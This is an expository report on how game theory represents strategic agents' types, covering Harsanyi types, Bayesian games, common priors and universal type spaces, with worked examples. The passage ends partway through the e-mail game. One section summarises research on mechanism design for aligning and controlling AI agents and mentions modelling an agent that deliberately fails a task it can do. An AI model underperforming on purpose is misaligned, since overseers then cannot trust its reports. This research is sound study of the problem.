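# Types of strategic agents: how to represent them, weigh them and classify them

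## The design problem and three meanings of "type"

Strategic agents are decision-makers whose results depend on each other's choices. Examples are two firms setting prices, two drivers at a junction, and a buyer's software bargaining with a seller's. They differ in what they want, what they know and how they behave, and they usually cannot see these differences in each other. Game theory, the mathematical study of such interactions, sorts the differences into *types*. Economists have used the word since the 1960s, and computer scientists who program agents adopted it later, often with a different meaning.

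The word "type" matters most to a designer who must decide how an agent will behave before knowing which agents it will meet. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka et al., 2010) gives the examples of rescue robots that arrive at the same earthquake site from different parts of the world, and a trading program that must work alongside older programs that nobody can alter any more. Different groups built these robots and programs at different times, without planning for them to meet. The designer controls one agent and cannot change its co-players (the other agents in the interaction). The paper covers co-players that share the agent's goal, but the same difficulty arises when interests conflict, or when they conflict in part, as in the example below.

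### The terms

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a game as two or more players, the strategies open to each, and a payoff function for each. The payoff function assigns every combination of strategies a number that measures how much the player values the outcome, which may be a sum of money, a win or a feeling of guilt.

Here, "policy" means what game theorists call a strategy, a complete rule that gives an agent's action, or the odds of each action, after every possible history of play. If two players each choose between two actions in each of two rounds, a policy has to cover five situations (the start and the four possible outcomes of the first round), which makes 32 policies even without any use of chance. Over ten rounds, there are 349,525 situations and 2 to the power of 349,525 policies. A designer can't plan for co-players with each of these policies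 one by one, so they need some way to group the policies or pick out a few.

A best response is a policy that earns the most against a given co-player policy or mixture of policies. Players are in a Nash equilibrium when each player's policy is a best response to the others' policies, so nobody gains by changing alone. One action strictly dominates another if it earns more whatever the co-player does.

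All this assumes that the players know the game. John Harsanyi, the economist who brought types into game theory, studied games in which some players do not. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, Harsanyi (1967) used the term *incomplete information* for cases where some players lack full knowledge of the rules, such as another player's payoff function, available strategies or knowledge. He distinguished this from *imperfect* information, which concerns moves already made. A chess player who sees the whole board but cannot tell whether the opponent wants to win or lose has perfect but incomplete information.

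### Ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. The points below are from *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023), with the agent's points listed first.

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Agent defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The designer wants the agent to collect as many points as possible and does not care how many the co-player collects. The co-player's goals are unspecified and may or may not include maximizing its own points.

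If the two meet for a single round, the designer hardly needs to think about the co-player. Defecting strictly dominates, because it earns 4 instead of 3 against cooperation and 1 instead of 0 against defection. (Decision theorists disagree about one special case, where the co-player is a copy of the agent and will probably make the same choice.) But if both players defect for this reason, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

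Repetition changes the designer's position, because a co-player can now react. Let the two meet for ten rounds, and let the co-player follow one of three policies. Always Cooperate and Always Defect are what their names suggest. Tit for Tat cooperates in the first round and afterwards repeats whatever the other player did in the round before. It became famous in the early 1980s, when it scored highest in two tournaments of computer programs that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised. The designer is choosing between just two policies for the agent, Always Defect and Tit for Tat, whose totals over ten rounds are these:

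| Agent's policy | Against Always Cooperate | Against Always Defect | Against Tit for Tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Defect | 40 | 10 | 13 |
| Tit for Tat | 30 | 9 | 30 |

Over ten rounds, an agent that always defects scores 40 against Always Cooperate (4 points per round) and 10 against another defector (1 point per round). Against Tit for Tat, it scores 4 in the first round, when Tit for Tat cooperates, and 1 in each of the other nine, when Tit for Tat retaliates, for a total of 13. An agent that plays Tit for Tat cooperates in every round against Always Cooperate or another Tit for Tat, so it scores 3 points per round, or 30 in total. Against Always Defect, it scores 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 9.

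Always Defect is ahead by 10 points in one column and by 1 in the next, but behind by 17 in the last, so neither policy dominates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) says that in tournaments like Axelrod's, no policy does best against every group of competitors. Unconditional defection does best against competitors that ignore past moves, but unconditional cooperation is better against those that cooperate until the first defection against them and then always defect.

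The example ignores the effect of a known final round. If the agent knows that round ten is the last, it can cooperate with Tit for Tat for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, when no retaliation can follow. This earns 27 + 4 = 31 points, one more than it would get by cooperating throughout. A co-player who expects this has no reason to cooperate in round ten either. But then nothing done in round nine can affect round ten, so both should defect in round nine as well, and the same reasoning runs back to the first round. This argument, *backward induction*, leads two players who are certain of each other's rationality to defect throughout. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people instead play long games of known length much as they play games of uncertain length, except in the last few rounds. The policies in the example don't react to the approaching end, but this simplification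 makes little difference, because if the designer knows which of the three co-players the agent faces, no policy can beat the better of the two in the table by more than one point.

The idea of equilibrium does not settle the choice, so the designer still has to guess about the co-player. If both sides may pick any of the three policies, two defectors are in equilibrium, since either would drop from 10 points to 9 by switching to Tit for Tat and to 0 by switching to Always Cooperate. Two players of Tit for Tat are in equilibrium too, since either would lose 17 points by switching to Always Defect and gain nothing by switching to Always Cooperate. Each of the designer's two candidates is therefore part of an equilibrium. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that repeated games have a vast number of equilibria, and that if each player acts on a different one, the result may be neither an equilibrium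 nor a good outcome. Here, an agent built for the cooperative equilibrium gets 9 points against a co-player built for the other one, while the co-player gets 13.

### Three uses of one word

The designer thus has to form a view of the co-player's type, and what this means depends on whom one reads.

For Harsanyi, a type is a list of a player's private attributes, covering everything the player privately knows that bears on the game, including its preferences and its beliefs about the other players' types. In his example, two firms compete on price, and neither has precise information about the other's costs and finances, or about how much the other knows of its own. A firm's type is its particular combination of production costs, financial resources and state of information. We can picture chance drawing each firm from a large population of possible firms, after which each firm knows its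 own type but generally not its rival's. Harsanyi used this definition to build what are now called Bayesian games. Predicting a player's move from its type requires a further assumption about how players choose, and Harsanyi assumed that they maximise their expected payoff.

People who build agents often use the word in the opposite way. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) surveys the ways in which one program can predict another. In the family of methods it calls type-based reasoning, a type is a complete specification of behaviour that maps the history to probabilities for the next action. The mapping can be anything, such as a rule that an expert wrote by hand, a model fitted to earlier opponents, or even a procedure that keeps learning during the game. This approach is attractive because an agent that starts with a list of such types can often find the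 right one after a few observations, provided that the true type, or one similar enough, is on the list. Always Cooperate, Always Defect and Tit for Tat are types of this kind, which this report calls *policy types*.

A type can also be just a label for an opponent's style of play, such as "aggressive" or "defensive". Albrecht and Stone treat predicting such labels separately, as classification. In one example they discuss, researchers tagged recorded games of StarCraft, a strategy video game, with one of six strategies and trained programs to recognise them. An agent can keep a ready-made response for each label. Stone and colleagues similarly compare a good team player to a toolbox, with a tool for each class of teammates and a method for telling which class is present.

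A label covers many policies, which can make it useless for the decision at hand. Axelrod called a policy "nice" if it is never the first to defect, so Always Cooperate and Tit for Tat are both nice. A designer who is certain that the co-player is nice still cannot choose between Always Defect and Tit for Tat. Always Defect would earn 40 points against Always Cooperate but 13 against Tit for Tat, while Tit for Tat would earn 30 against either.

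Players with the same preferences can also behave differently if they have different expectations. For example, a co-player might care only about its own points and, like the designer, be choosing between Always Defect and Tit for Tat. If it expects to meet a defector, it will defect, for 10 points instead of 9. If it expects to meet Tit for Tat, it will play Tit for Tat, for 30 points instead of 13. Expectations matter beyond this small example. Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that two rational, self-interested players can cooperate until close to the end of a game of known length, despite backward induction, if one assigns some probability to the other having adopted Tit for Tat. It can even be enough that one player thinks the other *might* suspect it of having such doubts.

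Conversely, one behaviour can come from two preferences. A player might care only about finishing as far ahead of its opponent as possible. Always Defect gives this player a lead of 40 over Always Cooperate, no lead over another defector, and a lead of 4 over Tit for Tat (13 points to 9). Playing Tit for Tat against the same opponents would give it leads of 0, −4 and 0. So it always defects, whatever it expects of its opponent. Over ten rounds, it looks exactly like a self-interested player who expected the worst. But if both players are told beforehand that they are about to meet Tit for Tat, the self-interested one will switch to Tit for Tat, while the one who wants to be ahead will still defect.

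### Contents, probabilities and reuse

The designer needs only policies to fill in the score table, because once the co-player's policy is fixed, its motives make no difference to the total. This is a strong argument for defining types as policies. The argument for including motives is that they help predict what an agent will do in circumstances nobody has yet observed, as with the two defectors above. Albrecht and Stone note that it can be difficult to generalise from an agent's actions without knowing its preferences, and that some researchers therefore assume the agent is maximising some payoff function and infer that function from its actions. This assumption fails for an agent that makes mistakes or follows a fixed habit.

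Whatever the types contain, the designer also has to consider how probable each one is. Always Defect wins two of the three columns, by 10 points and by 1, but loses the third by 17, so counting columns would be a poor way to decide. The designer has to compare expected payoffs, weighting each column by the probability that the agent meets that co-player, and needs a source for those probabilities.

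The last question is whether the classes still hold when the *setting* changes, meaning the game being played, with its payoffs, its length and the information the players have. Even a change of length can affect them. Over *n* rounds against Tit for Tat, an agent that plays Tit for Tat earns 3*n* points and one that always defects earns *n* + 3. With two rounds, Tit for Tat earns more, 6 to 5. With one round, it earns less, 3 to 4, and becomes the same policy as Always Cooperate, because both cooperate once and there is no later round in which they could differ. Tit for Tat is also a rule about cooperating and defecting, so applying it to an auction or a division of money requires deciding which bids or shares count as defection. A taxonomy, in the sense of a division of agents into named classes meant for use in other settings, depends on players who reciprocate in one game doing something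 recognisably similar in the next, which has to be tested by experiment.

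## Why preferences alone do not define a type

A co-player's actions depend on its expectations as well as its preferences, as in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and some of those expectations are about the designer's own agent. A designer who lists the preferences a co-player could have and gives each a probability therefore still lacks some of the information needed to predict what it will do.

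### The regress

Call the players Row (he) and Column (she). The argument has four premises.

1. Row's best action depends on what Column will do.
2. What Column will do depends on her preferences and on what she expects Row to do.
3. What she expects Row to do depends on what she believes about his preferences, and on what she believes he expects of her.
4. What she believes he expects of her depends on what she thinks he believes about her preferences and about her own expectations, and so on without end.

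So Row may know the exact probability of every set of preferences Column could have and still not know how likely Column is to take each action.

The argument doesn't apply to every game. If Row has a strictly dominant action, the first premise is false and he can ignore Column. If Column has one, the second premise is false and her preferences are enough to predict her action. Self-interested players both have a strictly dominant action in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The regress matters in games where a player's best action depends on what the co-player does.

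Harsanyi called Row's probability distribution over Column's possible payoff functions his first-order expectation. Row's second-order expectation is a distribution over the first-order expectations she might have about him, his third-order expectation is a distribution over her second-order ones, and so on. The number of expectations grows quickly with more players. In a five-player game, each player has 4 first-order expectations and 16 second-order ones. Harsanyi blamed this regress for the slow progress of the theory of incomplete information. Mathematicians could define these sequences of distributions rigorously, but he thought any model built on them would be too cumbersome to use.

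### A Stag Hunt with doubtful players

The Stag Hunt is named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together, but can each catch a hare alone. In the version below, Row's payoff is listed first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A *friendly* player has these payoffs. An *exploiter* always defects. One possible reason is that it values defecting against a cooperator at 5 instead of 3, which makes defection strictly dominant.

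Suppose a friendly player thinks the co-player will cooperate with probability *q*. Cooperating earns 4*q* on average, and defecting earns 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*. Cooperating is at least as good when 4*q* ≥ 2 + *q*, so a friendly player cooperates only if *q* is at least 2/3.

Suppose Row and Column each think the other is friendly with probability 0.9, and this is common knowledge, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on. If friendly players cooperate, each of them earns 3.6 on average by cooperating and 2.9 by defecting, so friendly players can cooperate. But they may also fail to, because a friendly player who expects even friendly co-players to defect would earn 0 by cooperating and 2 by defecting.

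Now only Column's belief changes. A friendly Column thinks Row is friendly with probability 0.5, and Row knows this. Even if every friendly Row cooperated, Column would earn 2 on average by cooperating and 2.5 by defecting, so she defects. Row therefore expects defection whether Column is friendly or an exploiter, and he defects too, although he still thinks she is friendly with probability 0.9. If both are friendly, they get 2 each when they could have got 4 each.

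Column's actual belief doesn't even have to change. If she gives Row a 0.9 chance of being friendly but he is convinced that she gives him only 0.5, he will defect. If she doesn't know about his mistake, she may cooperate and earn nothing.

### Harsanyi's solution

Harsanyi's types combine preferences with beliefs about the other player's types. Each of Row's types has a probability distribution over Column's types, and each of Column's types has one over Row's. These distributions determine all the higher-order expectations, so nobody has to write out the infinite description.

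For example, suppose Column has three possible types: an exploiter, a confident friendly player who thinks Row is friendly with probability 0.9, and a doubtful friendly player who puts that probability at 0.5. Row is either an exploiter or a friendly player who gives probability 0.6 to the confident Column, 0.3 to the doubtful one and 0.1 to the exploiter. Friendly Row's first-order expectation is that Column is friendly with probability 0.9. His second-order expectation is that, if she is friendly, she is twice as likely to be confident about him as doubtful. To find his third-order expectation, we look up what each friendly Column thinks about Row's types. We can work out every higher order from the same numbers.

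The list also determines what the players do here. The doubtful Column defects because she cannot expect cooperation with a probability above 0.5. Friendly Row can therefore expect cooperation with a probability of at most 0.6, which makes cooperating worth 2.4 to him and defecting 2.6. He defects, and the confident Column, who can follow the same reasoning, defects too. Cooperation fails even when Row and Column each give the other a 0.9 chance of being friendly. If Row instead gives the confident Column a probability of 0.75 and the doubtful one 0.15, cooperating can be worth 3 to him, against 2.75 for defecting, so he and the confident Column can cooperate.

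In general, a *Bayesian game* consists of the following:

- a set of players, numbered 1 to *n*;
- for each player *i*, a set of actions Aᵢ, which may be complete policies if the game is long;
- for each player *i*, a set of types Tᵢ;
- for each player *i*, a payoff function uᵢ(a, t), which depends on everyone's actions a and may depend on everyone's types t;
- for each type tᵢ of player *i*, a probability distribution pᵢ(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) over the other players' types t₋ᵢ.

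Each player generally knows only its own type. Differences in payoffs can represent more than differences in taste. For instance, Row may not know whether a certain action is available to Column. Harsanyi treated an unavailable action as one that a player could take but never would, because its payoff is so low.

To predict play, let sᵢ be a rule that assigns an action, or odds over actions, to each type of player *i*. The rules form a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium* if, for every player *i* and every type tᵢ that can occur, the action sᵢ(tᵢ) maximises

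Σ pᵢ(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) · uᵢ(aᵢ, s₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ); t)

over all actions aᵢ in Aᵢ, where the sum runs over the possible types of the other players. In words, each type does as well as it can given its own beliefs and the other players' rules. At least one such equilibrium always exists when the players, types and actions are finite in number.

Row's rule has to specify what he would do as an exploiter, even though he knows that he is friendly. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, explained that this is because Column doesn't know he is friendly. Her choice depends on what every possible type of Row would do, so Row has to consider the types he might have been in order to predict her choice.

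When each player in the Stag Hunt gives the other a 0.9 chance of being friendly, there are three equilibria: friendly players all cooperate, all defect, or each cooperate with probability 20/27. In the third, each player faces a 2/3 chance that the other cooperates, which leaves friendly players indifferent between cooperating and defecting. If friendly Column instead gives Row only a 0.5 chance of being friendly, the only equilibrium is for everyone to defect. So adding beliefs to preferences can determine what a player does, but it does not always do so.

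### The common prior

Harsanyi usually also assumed a *common prior*, a single probability distribution p(t₁, …, tₙ) over everyone's types, which all players know. Each player forms its beliefs by updating this distribution on its own type, so that pᵢ(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) = p(tᵢ, t₋ᵢ) / p(tᵢ).

Players with a common prior can still hold different beliefs about each other. Suppose Row is drawn at random from a population in which half the players are friendly, and Column is drawn independently from one in which 90% are. Both players accept this distribution, but Row thinks Column is friendly with probability 0.9, while Column thinks Row is friendly with probability 0.5. These are the beliefs in the example where cooperation failed.

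Other beliefs do not fit any single distribution. Suppose Row, whatever his own type, thinks Column has a 0.9 chance of being friendly. A friendly Column thinks the same of Row, but an exploiting Column puts the chance at 0.5, perhaps because exploiters expect others to be like themselves. Row's beliefs imply that the two players' types are independent, while Column's imply that friendly players tend to meet friendly players, so no single distribution fits both. Harsanyi called games of this kind inconsistent. Equilibrium still makes sense in them, because its definition uses only each type's own beliefs. Reinhard Selten, another game theorist, suggested to Harsanyi a way to model them that treats every type as a separate player.

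In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III*, Harsanyi (1968) showed that if a common prior exists, it is essentially unique. He argued for using consistent models unless there are special reasons not to. Aumann later explained why economists let each person have their own preferences but not their own probabilities. He argued that tastes are personal, whereas we can ask an expert for a probability and can criticise someone for wishful thinking. People with different information may reasonably hold different probabilities, but Aumann saw "no rational basis" for a difference between people who have always had the same information.

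Aumann also pointed out what we lose without the common prior assumption. In one of his examples, whatever one player wins the other loses, and each player has a single best cautious action. If both play cautiously, Row wins 1 point from Column. Without a common prior, both can choose to gamble for 9 points instead, because each believes they will win with probability 2/3. Each then expects to gain 3 points on average, which is impossible for both. Aumann concluded that without a common prior, we can usually predict little about how a game will turn out, and that such an analysis hides the conflict of interest between the players.

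The best-known objection to common priors starts from Aumann's own theorem. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) shows that two people with the same prior must assign an event the same probability if their current probabilities for it are common knowledge. Yet apparently rational people often disagree in public. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, called this perhaps the most compelling argument against common priors, since an assumption that rules out such disagreement will fail to explain much of the world. The argument is weaker than it looks, because the theorem needs more than a common prior. People who argue in public may doubt each other's honesty or ability to reason, and then their real probabilities, or the way they reached them, are not common knowledge. Public disagreement therefore shows that some condition of the theorem fails, but that condition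 need not be the common prior.

Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, questioned whether the common prior assumption means anything. If types only describe players' current beliefs, there was never an earlier stage at which players held a prior, so it is unclear what sharing one would mean. If the earlier stage is real, players once had beliefs about which type they would be and even about their own future actions, which Gul considered foreign to the Bayesian approach. Harsanyi had already admitted that his model seems to require a moment when players exist without knowing their own attributes, and called this unrealistic.

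Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, replied to this criticism by looking for conditions on the players' present beliefs that could replace a shared past. In the Stag Hunt, one such condition compares two ratios. The first is friendly Row's odds that Column is friendly, divided by exploiting Row's odds that Column is friendly. The second is the same ratio for Column's beliefs about Row. If every pair of types is possible, a common prior exists exactly when the two ratios are equal. In the inconsistent example, they are 1 and 9. This condition does not refer to a time before the players had types, so it answers Gul's worry about meaning, but it gives no reason to expect real players to meet it.

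*Uncommon priors require origin disputes* (Hanson, 2006) argues that agents' beliefs about where their priors came from can give them a reason to share the same priors. Suppose an agent learns that its manufacturer tossed a coin to decide whether it would start out trusting or suspicious, and that the coin had nothing to do with how trustworthy anyone is. The agent would have little reason to prefer the prior it got. Hanson shows that Bayesian agents who agree enough about the origins of their priors must have the same priors, though their priors can still differ if they disagree about those origins.

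Giving up the common prior also leaves behavior more constrained than Aumann's example suggests. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* disputes the claim that "anything can happen" without one. In the Stag Hunt, a friendly Column who thinks Row has only a 0.5 chance of being friendly will defect whether or not the two share a prior.

For a designer, the common prior is mainly a shortcut for inferring co-players' beliefs from the designer's own view of the population, instead of finding out what they believe. This is reasonable when everyone has seen the same public record of past encounters, but risky when co-players come from elsewhere and may not have seen it. For example, a designer who knows that 90% of Rows are friendly may predict cooperation from Columns who have never seen that figure and expect Rows to be unfriendly.

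### When fixed behaviour is enough

A designer might object that all this is unnecessary. Column's motives don't enter the agent's score, so the designer could assign probabilities directly to Column's actions or policies and choose a best response. Aumann reported a similar complaint about equilibrium analysis, that players should simply maximise their expected payoff given the probabilities they assign to what others will do.

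This is often good advice. The trading programs that nobody can now alter would behave the same way whatever they expected of a new agent, and an exploiter defects against everyone. Records of past play are enough even when co-players reason about the agent, as long as their expectations stay the same. If 90% of Columns have cooperated with Rows like the agent, and nothing has changed, the agent can expect a payoff of 3.6 from cooperating and does not need to know why the Columns cooperated.

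The approach fails when expectations shift. Suppose those records come from a time when 90% of Rows were friendly. New owners then replace many of the friendly Rows with exploiters, so that only half are friendly, and the Columns hear about it. A designer who relies on the old records still has the agent cooperate and expects 3.6. Although no Column's preferences have changed, the friendly Columns now defect, so the agent gets 0 when defecting would have earned 2. The designer may even cause such a shift if many people use the agent and co-players learn how it behaves.

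A more careful designer could include the news in the description of behaviour. For example, the policy could be to cooperate if, according to the latest reports, at least two thirds of Rows cooperate. This works in principle because news is part of the history. But the designer then has to specify how Column would respond to reports that nobody has published yet, and will probably end up asking what Column wants and what she would believe after reading them.

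The designer also needs another source of probabilities when there are no records. Aumann argued that players without records cannot simply guess, because they know that the others are also choosing their best actions given what they know. He proved that if this is common knowledge and the players share a prior, their choices form a *correlated equilibrium*. This generalises Nash equilibrium by letting players act on related signals, as drivers at a junction do with a traffic light, and no player gains by ignoring its own signal. Aumann concluded that equilibrium follows from the Bayesian view instead of competing with it, which is the conclusion Gul criticised. Even if Aumann is right, his result only helps a designer whose co-players are rational, know this about each other and share a prior. Old programs and people who make mistakes may not meet these conditions.

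### Bargaining with agents whose values are unknown

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) applies Harsanyi's framework to agents who will never meet. They live in parts of a very large universe that cannot affect each other, but each cares about what happens in the other parts. If resources spent on any one goal bring diminishing returns, all the agents might do better if each spent some on the others' goals. They cannot propose or enforce such a deal. The idea relies on decision theories in which an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents choose. Such an agent may have reason to cooperate because similar agents are then likely to do the same.

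In Treutlein's model, a type consists of an agent's values and its circumstances. A common prior assigns types to the *n* players, and an agent of type t updates on its own type to reach p(t′ | t), the probability that any given other player has type t′. Treutlein also assumes that the benefits an agent receives from different players simply add up. This would be true for someone who values total well-being across the universe, but not for someone who values the average. If α gives the action that each type takes, the expected utility of an agent of type t is

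u(t, t) + (n − 1) · Σ p(t′ | t) · u(t′, t),

where u(t′, t) is the utility that a player of type t′ produces for one of type t under α, and the sum runs over all types t′. The first term is what the agent does for itself. When *n* is very large, this hardly matters compared with the second term, which covers everyone else.

A compromise therefore benefits type t if t expects to gain more from players of other types than it expects to lose from players of its own type spending less on their shared values. The expected gain and loss are both weighted by p(t′ | t). An agent who is certain that all other players share its type cannot gain from trade, however well a compromise would suit its values.

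Treutlein works through a case with two equally common types, where each agent divides its resources between its own goal and the other type's. The compromise is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two types' gains over what they would get without a deal. The results below assume that every agent has one unit of resources and that the value of spending rises with its square root.

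| Probability that another player has the other type | Share of resources given to the other type's goal | Gain over no compromise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 41% |
| 0.25 | 10% | 5.4% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.6% |

The gains fall so fast because, at a lower probability, an agent expects fewer players of the other type to help it, and the compromise has each of them give less. Treutlein finds that gains fall more slowly if value rises with the logarithm of spending, since the first resources spent on a neglected goal are then worth much more. In both cases, agents with the same two sets of values give away half their resources or almost none, depending on what they believe about each other.

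Treutlein finds this compromise using *dependency equilibria*, an idea from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, in which each agent's action is the best one given what that action indicates about the others' actions. The Prisoner's Dilemma has such an equilibrium in which both players cooperate. Bayesian Nash equilibrium does not yield the compromise. Agents cannot affect what distant agents do, so each one's best response is to pursue its own values and ignore the others. Anyone who thinks only the effects of a choice should count will reject dependency equilibria, and with them the compromise. An agent may also doubt whether others reason according to dependency equilibria, which Treutlein handles by adjusting the probabilities p(t′ | t).

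Treutlein calls relaxing the common prior an important task for future work. A very large universe might contain something like the population from which Harsanyi imagined drawing players, but its inhabitants have no shared record that would show them what kinds of agents that population contains, and in what proportions. The common prior also gives each type exactly one set of beliefs, so two agents with the same values and circumstances cannot disagree about which other agents exist. To include both a confident and a doubtful agent with the same values, as in the Stag Hunt, a modeller would have to count whatever made one of them doubtful as part of that agent's circumstances.

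## Type spaces meant to contain every possible agent

Any short list of Harsanyi types leaves some out. Column's list in the Stag Hunt had friendly players who give Row a 0.9 or a 0.5 chance of being friendly, but none who gives Row a 0.7 chance, and adding that type would still leave out others. For players whose beliefs are probabilities, game theorists have built a set that contains every possible type, called the *universal type space*.

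### Building the universal type space

Mertens and Zamir gave the original construction in *Formulation of Bayesian analysis for games with incomplete information* (1985). Brandenburger and Dekel gave a more elementary one in *Hierarchies of beliefs and common knowledge* (1993). For two players, the more elementary construction works as follows.

It starts from a set Θ of basic facts, meaning everything the players may be uncertain about apart from each other's beliefs. In the Stag Hunt, Θ has four members, because Row and Column can each be friendly or an exploiter. A first-order belief is a probability distribution over Θ. A second-order belief is a distribution over pairs, where each pair combines a member of Θ with a first-order belief that the co-player might hold. A third-order belief also covers the co-player's second-order belief, and so on. If Δ(X) is the set of all probability distributions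 on X, then

X₀ = Θ, X₁ = X₀ × Δ(X₀), X₂ = X₁ × Δ(X₁), …

and a belief of order *k* is a member of Δ(Xₖ₋₁).

The pairs are necessary because Row may think that Column's beliefs depend on her preferences. For example, he might give probability 0.6 to a friendly Column who trusts him, 0.3 to a friendly Column who doubts him, and 0.1 to an exploiter who doubts him. Two separate distributions, one over her preferences and one over her beliefs, would not show that he expects an exploiter to doubt him.

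Many of these sequences are inconsistent. If Row's second-order belief assigns friendly Columns a total probability of 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, his first-order belief must also assign them 0.9, or he would hold two different probabilities for the same fact. A sequence is *coherent* if every belief agrees with all the lower-order beliefs on whatever they both cover. The construction keeps only coherent sequences and also requires each player to be certain that the co-player is coherent, certain that the co-player is certain of this, and so on.

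Each sequence that remains is a type. It may seem that we now need beliefs about the co-player's whole infinite sequence, and then beliefs about those beliefs. But a theorem by the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov shows that coherent distributions of every finite order fit together into exactly one distribution over the whole sequence. So if T is the set of types, each type in T corresponds to one distribution over Θ and the co-player's types, and each such distribution corresponds to one type:

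T ≅ Δ(Θ × T).

Harsanyi had used this form. Mertens and Zamir started with the infinite descriptions he wanted to avoid, and showed that those descriptions can always take the same form.

Every type on a short list like Column's generates a full sequence of beliefs, so the universal type space contains it. The space also contains types that fit no common prior, such as exploiters who expect others to be like themselves.

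However, the space is universal only relative to Θ. If Θ covers the players' preferences but not whether Column has a phone, no type has any belief about the phone. The space also shows which types are possible but not how common they are, so a designer still needs a source of probabilities. The space does not contain policies such as Tit for Tat. An old trading program without beliefs could be included only if the modeller invented preferences and beliefs that made its rule optimal.

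### AI agents as types

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, adapt the construction to AI agents. They study how a designer can set rewards and permissions for agents whose preferences and abilities are uncertain. When there is only one agent, its type *t* has four parts:

- A[t], the set of actions it can carry out;
- u[t], its payoff function;
- h[t], its belief about the state of the world;
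- π[t], a rule that gives, for each state of the world, the odds of each signal the agent may receive before it acts.

For a program that buys used cars, A[t] might include signing contracts, h[t] would be its initial belief about a car's condition, and π[t] would describe how accurately it can inspect the car.

Harsanyi treated an unavailable action as one with a very low payoff. Bergemann and colleagues instead list feasible actions separately, which lets them model how an agent can deliberately fail a task it can do but cannot fake success at one it can't. They also suggest that an AI agent's payoff function may be something the agent really pursues as a result of its training, or only a shorthand for choices coherent enough to be described as maximising something.

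With several agents, the types also need beliefs about the other agents. Bergemann and colleagues build them order by order. Let 𝒜 be the collection of possible action sets, Uⱼ the set of payoff functions that agent *j* might have, and Hⱼᵏ the set of its possible beliefs of order *k*. Then

Hᵢᵏ⁺¹ = Δ(Θ × Πⱼ≠ᵢ (𝒜 × Uⱼ × Hⱼᵏ)).

Agent *i*'s next-order belief is a distribution over the state of the world and, for every other agent, what it can do, what it wants and what it believes at the order below. A type consists of an agent's feasible actions, its payoff function and a coherent hierarchy of these beliefs. Signals now belong to a separate information structure instead of the type, because different agents' signals may be related, as when two programs read the same document. The agents and the designer agree on how signals arise but need not share a prior. The only restriction is that no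 agent rules out anything the designer considers possible.

Bergemann and colleagues call this space a benchmark. It includes every belief that could matter when agents interact strategically, so their theory can still apply if AI agents become better at strategic reasoning than people. They also expect we will best understand simpler or more robust approaches by comparing them with this limiting case. They do not claim that present AI agents have sophisticated higher-order beliefs, and they want designs that don't depend on the fine detail of such beliefs. Their examples with several agents use little of that detail.

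### Too many types to compute with

Even a very simple universal type space is too large for a computer to search. If the only basic fact is whether there is a stag in the forest, a first-order belief is a single number between 0 and 1. But a second-order belief is a distribution over pairs of a fact and such a number, and no finite list of numbers can describe every such distribution.

Even with rounded probabilities, the number of possible beliefs grows very quickly with each order. If every probability has to be a multiple of 0.1, there are 11 first-order beliefs and therefore 22 pairs. There are 44,352,165 ways to divide ten tenths among those pairs, and each is a second-order belief. The number of third-order beliefs has 73 digits.

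Mertens and Zamir showed that a game with finitely many states can approximate any game of this kind. They treat two types as close if their beliefs are nearly the same up to some high order, even if they differ a lot above it. Types that are close in this sense can behave very differently, so whether a designer could use a short list of types and lose little depends on what counts as a close approximation.

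### The e-mail game

In the best-known example, from Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989), two players must coordinate, but only one of them learns which of two games they are playing. The same argument works in a version of the Stag Hunt.

Row and Column are both friendly, and both know this. There is a stag in the forest with probability 0.49. If there is one, the payoffs are those of the Stag Hunt. If there isn't, a player who cooperates gets 0 whatever the other does, while defecting earns 2 or 3 as before. Only Row learns whether there is a stag. If there is, his computer automatically e-mails Column's, which automatically confirms, and his confirms the confirmation, until a message goes missing. Each message has a 1% chance of going missing. Each player sees how many messages their own computer has sent. (The probabilities 0.49 and 0.51 come from the Stanford Encyclopedia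 of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*.)

If it were common knowledge that there is a stag, both players could cooperate and get 4 each. We analyze the e-mail case starting with the shortest exchange.

1. If there is no stag, Row knows it and defects.
2. If Column receives no message, either there is no stag (probability 0.51) or Row's message went missing (0.49 × 0.01 = 0.0049). The chance of no stag is therefore 0.51/0.5149, or about 99%. Cooperating would earn at most 0.04 on average, and defecting earns at least 2, so she defects.
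3. If Row has sent one message and heard nothing back, he knows there is a stag. But either his message went missing (0.01) or it arrived and her confirmation went missing (0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099). The chance that she received nothing, and will defect, is 0.01/0.0199, or about 50.3%. He can expect her to cooperate with a probability of at most 49.7%. A friendly player needs at least 2/3 to cooperate, so he defects.
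4. If Column has received one message and no reply to her confirmation, her position is like Row's in step 3. There is a 50.3% chance that her confirmation went missing, which leaves Row with no reply, and we have just seen that he then defects. So she defects.

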